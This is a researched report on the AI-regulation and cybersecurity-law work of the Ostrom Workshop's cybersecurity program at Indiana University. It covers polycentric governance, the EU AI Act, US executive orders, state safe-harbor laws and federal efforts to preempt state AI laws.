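# What the Ostrom Workshop's cybersecurity program has said and done about AI regulation

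## Who speaks for the program, and what approach to regulation do they bring?

The Ostrom Workshop is a research center at Indiana University Bloomington whose scholars study how people make and enforce rules for things they share. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded it in 1973 as the Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis, and it took their names in 2012 (McGinnis 2020). In 2009, Elinor Ostrom became the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in economics, for her work on how communities manage shared resources.

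The Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance, one of the Workshop's several research programs, first focused on hacking, encryption and how the internet is run. Its longtime director, Scott Shackelford, and several colleagues have since taken up the regulation of artificial intelligence. Their subjects include the European Union's AI Act (a 2024 law that sets duties based on how risky a use of AI is), the executive orders US presidents use to instruct federal agencies, and US states' AI laws.

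### The people and their posts

The program took shape in 2016, when Indiana University's *Ostrom Workshop* page listed it among three that the center had set up or was setting up. Shackelford and Lee Alston, then the Workshop's director, came up with the idea together, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *New Ostrom program assesses issues of cybersecurity* (2017). Shackelford is a professor of business law and ethics at the university's Kelley School of Business, with a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate from Cambridge. He became acting director of the Workshop in August 2019, as WISH-TV's *IU’s Ostrom Workshop names executive director* reported, and took the post permanently in February 2020. Because he ran both the program and the Workshop for several years, it is easy to mistake his opinions for theirs.

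It is unclear whether he still runs either. On August 4, 2025, he started as the university's associate vice president for research and the Bloomington campus's vice chancellor for research. The Ostrom Workshop announced the move without mentioning his posts there. Indiana University's *Scott Shackelford* page lists him as the program's director, but it has no date and may be old. The Workshop's current list of working groups, which mentions a possible conference in 2027, names him as a contact for a group on law, economics and technology, so he is still involved there.

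Angie Raymond, also a professor of business law and ethics at Kelley, is Shackelford's colleague and co-author on AI. An undated Indiana University directory lists her as director of a different program, on data management and information governance, so strictly speaking her views come from outside the cybersecurity program. Others have narrower roles. Rachel Dockery, of the university's Maurer School of Law, wrote the main AI article with Shackelford. Sagar Samtani, another Kelley professor, joined Shackelford and Raymond in leading the university's part in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology convened in 2024. Isak Nti Asare, a Workshop affiliate, has spoken publicly for the university's cybersecurity clinic, where students advise clients such as local governments and schools.

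The program as a whole has worked mostly on subjects other than AI. Its Ostrom Workshop web page describes work on blockchain, "cyber peace" and the governance of space, but does not mention AI. This is weak evidence about its current work, because the page still refers to future cybercrime losses "by 2021." But its newer projects also tend to be about other subjects. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave a planning grant for CIRCUIT, the program's research center on cyber risk, which deals with insurance and catastrophic attacks on critical infrastructure.

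The Ostrom Workshop's description of the law, economics and technology group mentions AI. The group's organizers call AI's prominence "just the latest iteration" of an older pressure on lawyers, economists and engineers to understand one another. They plan monthly conversations leading to white papers. None of this amounts to a position on any AI law, and the positions that do exist come from individuals.

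### What polycentric governance means

The individuals share an approach called polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies make rules at several levels. These bodies overlap and adjust to one another, and no single body is in charge. The Ostroms and their students developed the idea by studying resources such as fisheries, and a fishery is still the easiest example to understand.

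Suppose twenty boats fish one lake. A skipper who takes ten extra fish in the spawning season keeps all ten, but those ten, left alone, would have added thirty fish to next year's stock. The twenty boats share that loss equally, so the skipper loses only one and a half fish, and taking the ten seems worthwhile. When all twenty skippers reason this way, each gains ten fish and loses thirty.

The textbook remedies for overfishing in a shared lake are government quotas or dividing the lake into private property. Ostrom (2010) argued in *Beyond Markets and States* that there are other options, because people who share a resource often write and enforce workable rules themselves. The skippers might agree on a closed season, take turns watching for violations, and fine anyone who breaks the rules.

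That is self-government, but so far it has only one center. It becomes polycentric when a village on the far shore sets its own season, a regional agency limits what factories may discharge into the water, and a court hears disputes between the villages. Each of these bodies can make some decisions on its own but has to accept the decisions the others make.

The same product can fall under several bodies with different powers and territories. For software that ranks job applicants, a state legislature might require employers to tell applicants that they use software to evaluate them. A federal agency can pursue an employer whose hiring breaks discrimination law, with or without software. The EU AI Act classifies hiring as a high-risk use, which creates duties for a company that sells the software in Europe. A standards body can't punish anyone, but it might publish a method for measuring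 whether the software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

Advocates expect three benefits from such an arrangement. States can experiment, with one trying notices while another tries compulsory audits. They can learn from each other, if the audits catch faults that the notices missed and legislators in the first state become aware of it. State law also provides a backup, because it remains in force if the federal agency loses its budget or its interest.

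But each benefit depends on a condition that is harder to meet for software than for fish. Learning from states' experiments requires someone to measure the results. Villagers can count a catch, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that a program did the rejecting, let alone why. Even in cybersecurity, a much older field, the organizers of the Workshop's group on "cyber public health" call data their biggest challenge and say they have "precious little of it." Backup works only if the bodies fail separately. If the state, the agency and the EU all rely on one standards body's flawed test, they will all miss the same fault.

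Other complaints are more familiar. Even many rule-makers can leave a problem unaddressed if each assumes it belongs to another. Their rules can conflict, as when one regulator wants a company to collect data on applicants' race to test for bias and another restricts the collection. They can free-ride, because investigating a complicated model costs money and the findings help every state, which gives each state a reason to let another pay. And when something goes wrong, four bodies with partial authority can each blame the other three.

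Most polycentric schemes also give companies a role in writing standards and codes of conduct. Wu (2025), comparing AI rule-making in the United States and China, argues that emerging AI norms empower the private sector to embed itself in public policymaking, which is a reason for caution. A defender of polycentric governance could reasonably answer that companies also lobby single national regulators, and that one body is easier to capture than a dozen. But this assumes that the dozen have staff who can read a technical standard and object to it.

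The deepest difficulty may be the analogy itself. The fishers on the lake know one another, can see the water, and go hungry if their rules fail. A company that trains an AI model may be an ocean away from the people it affects and lose nothing when the rules fail them. It's also unclear what the shared resource is, though Raymond would probably say data. "Without data, there is no AI," she told the Kelley School of Business in a profile from about early 2024. In the same interview she complained that the many regulatory structures "coming from many different places" keep data in silos, and said researchers need a way past them. This is a real objection to overlapping rule-makers, and it shows that adding centers of authority has drawbacks even for someone inside the Workshop who is sympathetic to its tradition. It doesn't refute the approach, since Raymond wants people to build arrangements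 for sharing data, which is very much in line with Ostrom's thinking.

### "Governing AI" and the driverless car

The earliest full statement of the approach as applied to AI is *Governing AI* (Shackelford and Dockery 2019), an article posted in November 2019 and published in a Cornell law journal in 2020. In the abstract, Shackelford and Dockery describe the spread of AI into phones, vehicles and medical devices, and the many governments, industries and users with a stake in it. They write that state, national and international regulators are all weighing their next steps, "but with little sense of how their efforts can build on" each other. They conclude that AI calls for new forms of "nested governance," particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, and they look to polycentric governance for lessons on how to build it.

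AI rules already come from many places. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists national strategies, an African Union strategy, codes of conduct from the G7 and ASEAN, EU legislation, a network of government safety institutes, international standards organizations and a Council of Europe convention. Shackelford and Dockery find coordination missing, and the definition of "polycentric" requires bodies to take account of one another. Without that requirement, recommending polycentric governance would mean recommending what already exists. An advocate of one strong national regulator could accept their diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion.

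"Nested" also differs slightly from "polycentric," and much of the later argument about state laws concerns that difference. In a nested system, smaller units make rules within limits that larger ones set, but how tight those limits should be is left open. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would easily fit this description, but one that displaced state rules altogether (lawyers call this preemption) would leave states no rules of their own to make within the federal limits.

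The article uses autonomous vehicles as its case, and Shackelford has studied their regulation in the United States, Europe and China. They are a sensible choice because they fall under both federal and state jurisdiction in the United States. The federal government sets safety standards for how vehicles are built, while states license drivers and write the rules of the road. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, so neither level of government can fully regulate it alone.

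*Future of AI Is in the States*, a study by other scholars, also uses autonomous vehicle policies as evidence about states as places of experiment. It warns that governments and scholars "have yet to establish a common and integrated framework" for governing AI. Shackelford and Dockery had described a similar problem several years earlier, when they found regulators working without much sense of each other's efforts.

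Driverless cars, however, are an easy case for polycentric regulation. A crash happens in a particular place, people notice it, and police and insurers record it. A state that allows testing on its roads also bears much of the risk itself. The effects of a general-purpose chatbot aren't tied to one place in this way. Shackelford and Dockery were writing three years before ChatGPT and more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so their choice of driverless cars is understandable. Still, the support that cars provide for polycentric rules applies only partly to models that one company releases everywhere at once.

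The approach is also limited to who should make rules and how the rule-makers should fit together. Two people could accept it and still disagree completely about whether police should use facial recognition, or what an AI company should owe to somebody its product has harmed. The article is therefore best read as the source of a habit that recurs in Shackelford's later public comments, and is a poor guide to what he would say about any particular clause of a bill. H2O's *AI and the Law*, an open casebook for law students, assigns three of the article's sections as an overview of corporate and international forms of AI governance.

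### The book about the internet, and the op-eds

Shackelford set out this general outlook most recently in *Forks in the Digital Road*, a history written with Scott Bradner and published by Oxford University Press in May 2024. The book covers decisions that shaped the internet and what would have followed from the alternatives. Stanford Law School's *In Print* notice lists its questions: what if the designers had built in encryption from the beginning, what if Tim Berners-Lee had patented the World Wide Web, and what if Section 230, the US provision that shields internet platforms from civil liability, had taken a different form? The common theme is that choices made quickly, by a few people under pressure, can last for decades. For example, lawmakers are still arguing about Section 230, which dates from 1996.

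Shackelford and Bradner don't use the book's history to argue for regulating AI early. Klaus Stoll, in CircleID's *Book Review*, reports with evident relief that "AI is never mentioned." They end by presenting polycentric governance as the model for the internet and calling for "more experimentation and less theorizing." Stoll liked the book but thought this call undermined itself, since the closing part left him wanting more theory to guide the experiments. His objection is fair and applies to AI as well, because an experiment needs a prediction that could turn out wrong, and "many bodies should cooperate" isn't one. If early choices are hard to reverse, as the history suggests, that is a reason to regulate early, but early mistakes in regulation would be hard to reverse too.

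Shackelford has written for newspapers and websites for at least a decade, including the Christian Science Monitor, the Huffington Post, Slate, the San Francisco Chronicle and The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The older pieces are about cybersecurity. Coursalytics' page *Scott Shackelford* lists four from October 2016 to April 2017, on encryption, on preventing online crime cheaply, on whether cybersecurity should be a human right and, with Steve Myers, on using the technology behind Bitcoin for security. In March 2020 he wrote about how different countries fight disinformation. According to WordDisk's summary, he reached a conclusion that fits the polycentric outlook, that there is no magic solution but plenty to learn from others.

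The legal research site LLRX archives two of his later pieces. In one, he examined the FBI's removal of malicious code from privately owned computers without the owners' knowledge, during attacks on Microsoft Exchange software, and asked how far the government's power to do this should reach. In the other, before the 2022 midterm elections, he, Dam Hee Kim and Anjana Susarla graded Facebook, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube on their readiness for misinformation. LLRX files that article under AI, among other headings, but it is about the conduct of social media companies.

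None of these seven pieces is about regulating AI, but they are only a sample, which ends just before ChatGPT made AI regulation a common topic on opinion pages. By early 2024 the balance of his work had shifted toward AI. According to the Kelley profile from that time, he was writing with Raymond on AI governance and human rights, preparing a chapter on AI for a book about the metaverse with the economist Jeff Prince, and planning a survey of state AI proposals that his students would carry out with Microsoft.

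## What have they said about the EU AI Act and federal executive action?

Members of the program have said relatively little about the EU AI Act, given its importance. Their main comparison of AI policies around the world came out in 2022, two years before the Act became law. Their clearest comments on a US executive order concern one that President Trump has since revoked. The comparison and the comments both show what they expected of governments, and enough has happened since to check some of those expectations.

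### What the Act requires

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the law's structure to Europe's product safety rules. The Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers and bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. Below that is the high-risk tier, which includes hiring. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage the risks, document how the software works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The maker of a simple chatbot mainly has to tell people they are talking to a machine, and makers of most spam filters have no new duties.

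General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, don't fit these tiers well, because the same model can write a poem or rank applicants. The Act therefore gives their makers separate duties, including writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them, including with fines, only from August 2026.

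Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in May the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the deadlines and fit the Act better to laws on particular sectors. This account comes from FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an op-ed skeptical of European regulation in general.

### Counting words in national AI strategies

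Shackelford, Asare and colleagues examined whether countries' AI plans were converging on the same principles in *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2022), published in the UCLA Journal of International Law and Foreign Affairs. Dockery and Raymond are among its five authors, so the article comes close to a shared statement by the people covered in this report, though the program never adopted it as a position. They were partly looking for early signs of customary international law, which can form when enough states behave alike and regard the behavior as obligatory, and which binds states without a treaty.

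They surveyed more than forty national strategies and used a program to count keywords in 27 of them, one document per country. The keywords fell under seven headings: transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fairness, human-centered design and public benefit. They used each heading's count as a rough proxy for how much attention a government gave it, and they also read the documents closely. They included strategies from France, Germany and other EU members but not the EU's own, and they did not discuss the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021.

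The countries divided their text among the headings in roughly similar ways, giving far more to public benefit and accountability than to the rest. The authors concluded that state practice was converging, above all on public benefit, and that this was a good basis for international cooperation. They judged privacy probably the most divergent of the seven headings. Canada's policy treated it as a human right, Finland put making data available to businesses first, and Russia's strategy left out privacy rights.

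A word count doesn't distinguish between plans to use AI and warnings about it. Singapore planned to use AI to automate all immigration clearance, while French and Canadian documents warned that AI used for security could lead to mass surveillance. Both kinds of passage raise the score for security. The authors acknowledged such problems, noting that "private" usually referred to the private sector and that Japan scored high on human-centered design mostly because its strategy discussed "human resources."

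Their keyword analysis has problems they didn't discuss. Their list for accountability has more than thirty terms, including "law," "model" and "organization," while the list for human-centered design has seven, so almost any policy document would score well on accountability. They also say in one passage that "human" is the most used keyword of all, and in another that "public" is.

The close reading is therefore better evidence than the counts, and it supports the more modest conclusion that governments like to discuss the same subjects. Even on accountability, the authors found no agreement about how to achieve it or how much responsibility the state, companies and civil society should each bear. Strategy documents are also weak evidence of customary law, because in them a government announces what it would like to do and says little about what it thinks it is legally obliged to do.

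Shackelford and colleagues raise some of the best objections to their own project. They ask what a national strategy can accomplish when AI crosses borders. They see value in many governments and companies trying different approaches, but only if those efforts are coordinated. Otherwise, they warn of "gridlock and a chaotic fracturing of governance." They add that human rights are not part of the typical commercial model for technology, and that national strategies often miss this. This strong point makes voluntary commitments from companies look like a weak foundation.

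### Two complaints about silos

The same article criticizes governments for "putting up silos around specific technologies." It argues that policymakers who write separate plans for AI, blockchain and quantum computing will always be chasing the latest trend, and suggests that strategies for governing data might deal better with the underlying problems.

The article was about governments dividing up their rules by technology. Raymond complained to the Kelley School about a similar-sounding but different problem, that overlapping regulatory structures keep data in silos. A single law covering every technology would end the first problem but might leave the data in silos.

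European law offers a small test of Raymond's complaint. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of sensitive data such as people's ethnicity, which bias tests need. The AI Act contains a narrow exception that lets makers of high-risk systems use such data, with safeguards, to find and correct bias. Overlapping rules therefore don't have to block the use of data if legislators write an exception. It helped that the same legislature was responsible for both laws. Raymond's complaint has more force when European and American law conflict, because no one has the same power over both.

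### Soft law at PTC'23

Shackelford returned to international comparison in January 2023 at PTC'23, the annual conference of the Pacific Telecommunications Council. According to PTC's published summary, he compared how the members of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, were evaluating their cybersecurity strategies, and found wide variation. He noted that more and less developed countries have different laws, which makes it hard to build norms together. This was more cautious than the article's talk of convergence. He also described the Ostrom Workshop as a focus for a regional "knowledge commons" on privacy and AI, a shared store of lessons that AI would help to collect and track.

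For accountability, Shackelford looked to soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and to "naming and shaming" rather than specific penalties. His example was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The protocol only partly fits this approach. Countries that miss their targets get help and scrutiny more often than punishment, but the targets are binding, and the treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Scientists can also measure those chemicals in the atmosphere, whereas biased hiring software is hard to detect, and a company can't be shamed for bias that nobody has found. Shackelford stressed transparency on the panel, which would help, although a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out.

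The summary contains nothing about the AI Act. I found no op-ed or press comment on the Act by Shackelford, Raymond or an affiliate of the program.

### The executive orders

In their 2022 article, Shackelford and colleagues found few actual commitments and no new funding in Trump's February 2019 executive order launching the American AI Initiative. They thought the wider US strategy lacked a clear timeline and measurable milestones, which left the Biden administration plenty to do. They also worried that talk of an "AI race" would encourage countries to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder.

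President Biden signed a much longer order on October 30, 2023. *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, in Scientific American, called it the country's farthest-reaching official AI policy to date and noted that it went beyond earlier voluntary agreements with companies. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and told the Commerce Department to work on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it.

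The Indiana Daily Student's *Experts weigh benefits, pitfalls of Biden's executive order tackling AI risks* (2023) reports reactions from Raymond and Isak Asare. Neither spoke for the cybersecurity program, and Shackelford does not appear in the article. Raymond was mostly favorable and called the order a bigger step in the right direction than earlier administrations had taken. She liked that it set out which questions regulators should ask first, which she thought would reduce the risk of overregulating something they did not yet understand. But she thought the government usually acts on AI with good intentions and then falls short in implementing standards. If federal agencies did implement the standards this time, she said, other institutions could follow their example.

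Asare was more doubtful. He said the order relied on the goodwill of companies and would not immediately change the AI economy, and that its standards would matter only once people applied them. He also wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, which no president can do by order. He compared the situation to "very nice curtains on a house that has a cracked foundation." His remark about goodwill was fair for much of the order but a little too sweeping, because the reporting duty for the most powerful models was compulsory.

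The student paper didn't mention that executive orders aren't permanent, the weakness that proved decisive. Robert Brunner, an associate dean at the University of Illinois, raised this in an interview with the university's News Bureau. He thought the order was probably a net positive, but pointed out that a new president could take office in January 2025.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI along with many others, according to the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Three days later he signed an order on American leadership in AI. The order required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to change or drop whatever stood in the way of the new policy, and it called for an AI Action Plan. King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift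 in AI Policy* describes the aim as keeping the US lead in AI while minimizing regulatory hurdles, and notes that by February 6 a federal office was asking the public what the plan should contain. No statement by a member of the program on the revocation or the new order has turned up.

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, so Raymond's hope that agencies would set an example was never fully tested. Asare was right that the order wouldn't change much quickly, though it ended for political reasons before a lack of company goodwill could undermine it. His description better fits a later Trump order. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to advanced models.

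### Does Europe set the standard or run one of the experiments?

Outside Europe, the AI Act matters most if other countries follow it, and scholars disagree about whether and how they will. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named one route the "Brussels effect." For example, a company that sells hiring software in forty countries would have to keep logs and let a person overrule the software to keep its European customers. If maintaining a separate European version costs more than it saves, the company will sell the European version everywhere. Employers in Brazil then get software built to European rules, even though Brazil has no such law. The company may even lobby Brazil to pass one so that local competitors face the same costs.

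This depends on the company finding it expensive to split its product and being unwilling to leave Europe. FII Institute reports that OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, recently withdrew from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory risk. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't be the whole explanation. But a company that leaves Europe has no reason to follow European rules elsewhere. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, a 2025 article, argues that the Act will probably be influential but that the mechanisms for spreading it are currently limited. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, starts from Bradford's broader picture, in which Europe, the United States and China compete as regulatory powers.

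Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers a rival account in which the Act is one experiment among several. Crum thinks its influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance," in which regulators set broad aims, try different means, compare the results and revise. One reason is that AI is so uncertain that regulators everywhere have grounds to step in and weigh its promise against its dangers. The other is that the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended. The second reason seems stronger, because a country can copy a numerical limit on a chemical directly, but if it copies a duty to assess and manage risks, it still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

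The program's writing is clearly closer to Crum's view than to Bradford's. The 2022 article treats European countries as a few among dozens and describes South Korea's strict privacy law as a predecessor of the GDPR. At PTC'23, Shackelford called international agreements on AI and cybersecurity an iterative, always evolving process. The only hint of Bradford's view is the article's passing remark that AI developers operating in Europe will have to take the GDPR into account. All this follows from polycentric governance, but the article compared governments' plans, and an experimentalist would want to compare results.

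The Act has some features of polycentric governance. National authorities enforce much of it, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and standards bodies work out technical details. Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* uses the polycentric framework to analyze how Europe governs AI. Someone who favors many centers of authority could reasonably support the Act or oppose it.

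Later events have weakened the idea that governments were converging. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, contrast the EU's comprehensive framework with a piecemeal and voluntary approach at the US federal level. Similar vocabulary in governments' national strategies was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would pass similar laws. The earlier article's warning about fracturing has held up better, though it was also the safer prediction.

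Shackelford's expectation of constant revision has also come true in Europe. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to extend the high-risk deadlines before most of the high-risk duties had taken effect. That should bother an experimentalist, because even if the negotiators had good reasons, they couldn't have learned from how those rules worked in practice.

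## What have they said about state laws on AI and cybersecurity?

Shackelford has written in more depth about state cybersecurity laws than about any state's AI law. American states have been trying different cybersecurity laws for more than twenty years, and *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) compares them and reports a survey of organizations in Indiana. Boustead and Makridis work at other universities, and the paper is not a position of the program.

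### One breach in two states

Many state laws require organizations that hold personal data to keep it reasonably secure, without specifying how. Some states have added a safe harbor, which gives a company legal protection if it follows a named standard.

Suppose a company with forty employees sells hearing aids online and installs software updates once a month. A supplier releases an urgent fix for a security flaw. Nine days later, before the company has installed it, a hacker uses the flaw to copy the records of 20,000 customers. Some of them sue, arguing that a careful company would have installed the fix within a week.

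If this happens in Indiana, which had no safe harbor when the 2023 article came out, a court has to decide after the fact whether monthly updates were reasonable. The company can't win just by showing that its competitors did the same. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be less careful than the law requires.

The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has proposed a test for such disputes. Under this test, a company's security was unreasonable if an alternative would have satisfied

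B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

Here B is the burden of the security measures, P is the probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. The subscript 1 marks the measures the company had, and 2 marks the alternative. Suppose weekly updates would cost an extra $10,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 million breach from 5% to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $20,000 a year. That $30,000 reduction is more than the updates would cost, so the company should have updated weekly.

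Shackelford and colleagues praise the test but doubt that a small business owner could use it, and they point out that the numbers it requires often don't exist. The missing numbers matter because the outcome depends on them. If the chance of a breach was really 0.5%, and weekly updates would have cut it to 0.2%, the updates would have saved only $3,000 in expected losses and the company would win.

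A 2018 Ohio law gives the company another defense against negligence claims over a breach. The company must prove that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to one of several recognized frameworks. If its framework calls for monthly updates, it will probably win, even though it failed the Sedona test on the same numbers. Its customers then bear the loss. But companies know in advance what will protect them, which gives them a reason to adopt a program before a breach.

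Ohio gives companies a year to comply with a revised framework, according to Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, while Connecticut gives them six months. The Ohio defense applies to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so it may not help against an Indiana customer who sues in Indiana.

Other states have copied Ohio's safe harbor law. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, says Ohio prompted the laws that followed, and the lawyer Rajeev Raghavan, in *Reducing Your Exposure*, counts a growing number of them. The underlying standard is still vague, however. *Revisiting Reasonable Cybersecurity* calls the legal frameworks "muddled and incomplete" and says the costs of poor security don't necessarily fall on those most to blame. A safe harbor makes the law clearer for companies, but it can also make those costs even less likely to fall on those most to blame.

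### What Indiana's organizations reported

Shackelford and his co-authors prefer Ohio's approach, mainly because it lets companies choose from several frameworks. Indiana's attorney general proposed a safe harbor in 2020 that would have recognized only one, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and the proposal failed. They partly blame its rigidity but give no source for that explanation.

State and university partners emailed more than 3,000 public and private organizations in Indiana for their survey and received 197 complete responses, a rate of about 6%. Organizations with more than 250 employees made up 19% of the sample but only about 1% of all Indiana organizations, and people who care about cybersecurity were probably more likely to reply. The authors acknowledge both problems and call the results exploratory. The clearest pattern is the gap between small organizations and the rest.

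| | 50 or fewer employees | More than 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about a cyber incident | 38% | 64% |
| Took steps to prevent one | 74% | 94% |
| Took steps to limit the damage | 56% | 87% |
| Had cyber insurance | 36% | almost 70% |
| Used an outside framework for decisions | 17% | 48% |
| Had an incident in the past three years (of those who answered) | 9% | 41% |

The last row doesn't show that small organizations are safer, because according to the article they may fail to notice attacks. The article's summary table reverses one result. It lists larger organizations as expecting less harm from an incident, but in the text they expect more (67 on a 100-point scale, compared with 52 for small organizations).

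A more important mistake is the authors' claim that most small and medium-sized businesses use the NIST framework. By their own figures, 17% of small organizations used any outside framework, and 53% of those used NIST's, which is about 9% of small organizations. A third of all respondents didn't know whether their organization used a framework. This weakens the case for a safe harbor as a way to help small businesses, since it rewards using a framework and few of them seem to use one. The authors' partial answer is to turn the frameworks into short lists of steps that a small business can understand and afford.

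Insurers may already be doing some of this work. Of the respondents with cyber insurance, 48% said their insurer required security measures, most often employee training. This is an example of the private rule-making that polycentric governance theory predicts.

The survey can't show whether safe harbors work, because it covers one state at one time, and that state had no safe harbor. A comparison of breaches in Ohio and Indiana before and after 2018 would be much better evidence, although companies that don't detect breaches would distort that comparison too.

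The authors mainly recommend a "common floor" of widely accepted practices, with extra guidance for particular sectors and more effort to teach consumers their rights. They also write that it is impossible to state a baseline that fits all circumstances. The two claims are compatible if the floor is very low, but a floor that low wouldn't settle many lawsuits.

### Shackelford on state AI laws

Shackelford has said much less about state AI laws. The only comment found concerns a 2024 Indiana law that requires disclaimers on campaign messages containing fabricated media. In the Indiana Daily Student's *Holcomb signs bill requiring election campaign communications with fabricated media* (2024), he said his main concern was that, with Congress gridlocked, states would put forward competing proposals that platforms and users would find hard to navigate. He gave the example of someone who has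 moved away but still follows elections back home, and who becomes liable after sharing something by mistake.

His comment is a common complaint about the patchwork of state laws, and it is similar to the warning about uncoordinated rules in his 2022 article on national AI strategies. The 2023 article calls the states "active laboratories" but also describes their laws as confusing and sometimes conflicting. In his comment, he doesn't say who should coordinate the states when Congress can't.

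The Kelley School of Business announced that his students would survey state AI proposals with Microsoft. The results might have answered that, but none have turned up in print or online. Microsoft sells products that many of these proposals would regulate, so readers of any results would want to know who chose the survey questions.

### What the states have passed

Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in May 2024. It requires developers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, according to lawyers writing in The Indiana Lawyer that year. "Reasonable care" raises the same difficulty as "reasonable cybersecurity," and Colorado's legislators chose a similar solution. The law as passed offers a defense to companies that follow a recognized AI risk framework and find and fix their own violations. Texas's 2025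 law, which bans AI built for purposes such as encouraging self-harm, has a comparable provision. Shackelford has made few comments on AI laws, but his work on safe harbors is relevant to these provisions.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* cites Illinois, which forbids employers to set up hiring software to infer an applicant's race from a zip code. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California's 2025 law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same themes, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

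Indiana has been more cautious. The Indiana General Assembly's *SEA 150* (2024) created a task force to study how state agencies use AI. Its members include legislators, state technology officials and an academic who specializes in ethics. The task force's first report, the Indiana General Assembly's *AI Task Force Final Report* (2024), dealt with giving one standing committee responsibility for bills on emerging technology. Smith (2025) reported that at a meeting in August 2025, a legislative technology official suggested learning from the early car industry, where courts and lawmakers took years to work out who was liable when brakes failed. The task force is due to finish in December 2027.

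The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that year. States enacted about 9% of them. Most of those laws concerned government use of AI or state investment and placed no direct duties on companies. Legislators were moving away from broad laws like Colorado's toward narrow disclosure rules.

### The campaign to override state laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop the states by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill. Hung (2026) points out that the moratorium went further than most preemption because it would have barred state laws even if they didn't conflict with any federal law. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

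President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim on December 11, 2025. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers "onerous." States on the list could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to look for other grants they could make conditional. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

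An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The threat to funding can work without a judge, since a legislature may drop a bill to protect a grant. Brian Jones, an Indiana lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Trump’s executive order on AI creating uncertainty for businesses*, thought the order wasn't aimed at his state, which had no comprehensive AI law. No comment on the order by a member of the program has turned up.

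Another lawyer in the same article, Brian McGinnis, guessed that some states would stop passing AI laws until the courts had ruled. Some may have, but the Associated Press reported six months after the order that states were increasingly regulating AI (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*, 2026).

Colorado was the main exception. The order had singled out its law, and in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement about two months before the law was due to take effect. The political scientist Stefani Langehennig recounts in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation* that Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law reluctantly, supported a federal pause on state AI laws even before the order.

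In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Jung (2026) describes as the latest attempt to preempt state AI laws. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

The dispute over state AI laws doesn't strictly follow party lines. Indiana's Republican attorney general, Todd Rokita, joined 35 others in writing to Congress against preemption. Florida's Republican attorney general went further in the fall of 2026 and sought to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology* (2026).

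### Is a patchwork worth having?

Critics of state AI laws usually start with the cost of complying. A company selling hiring software nationwide may need different notices, records and tests for different states, and a small company has fewer sales to cover the legal bills. Defenders reply that businesses routinely deal with such differences. Tech Policy Press compares AI laws to building codes and road rules, which also vary by state.

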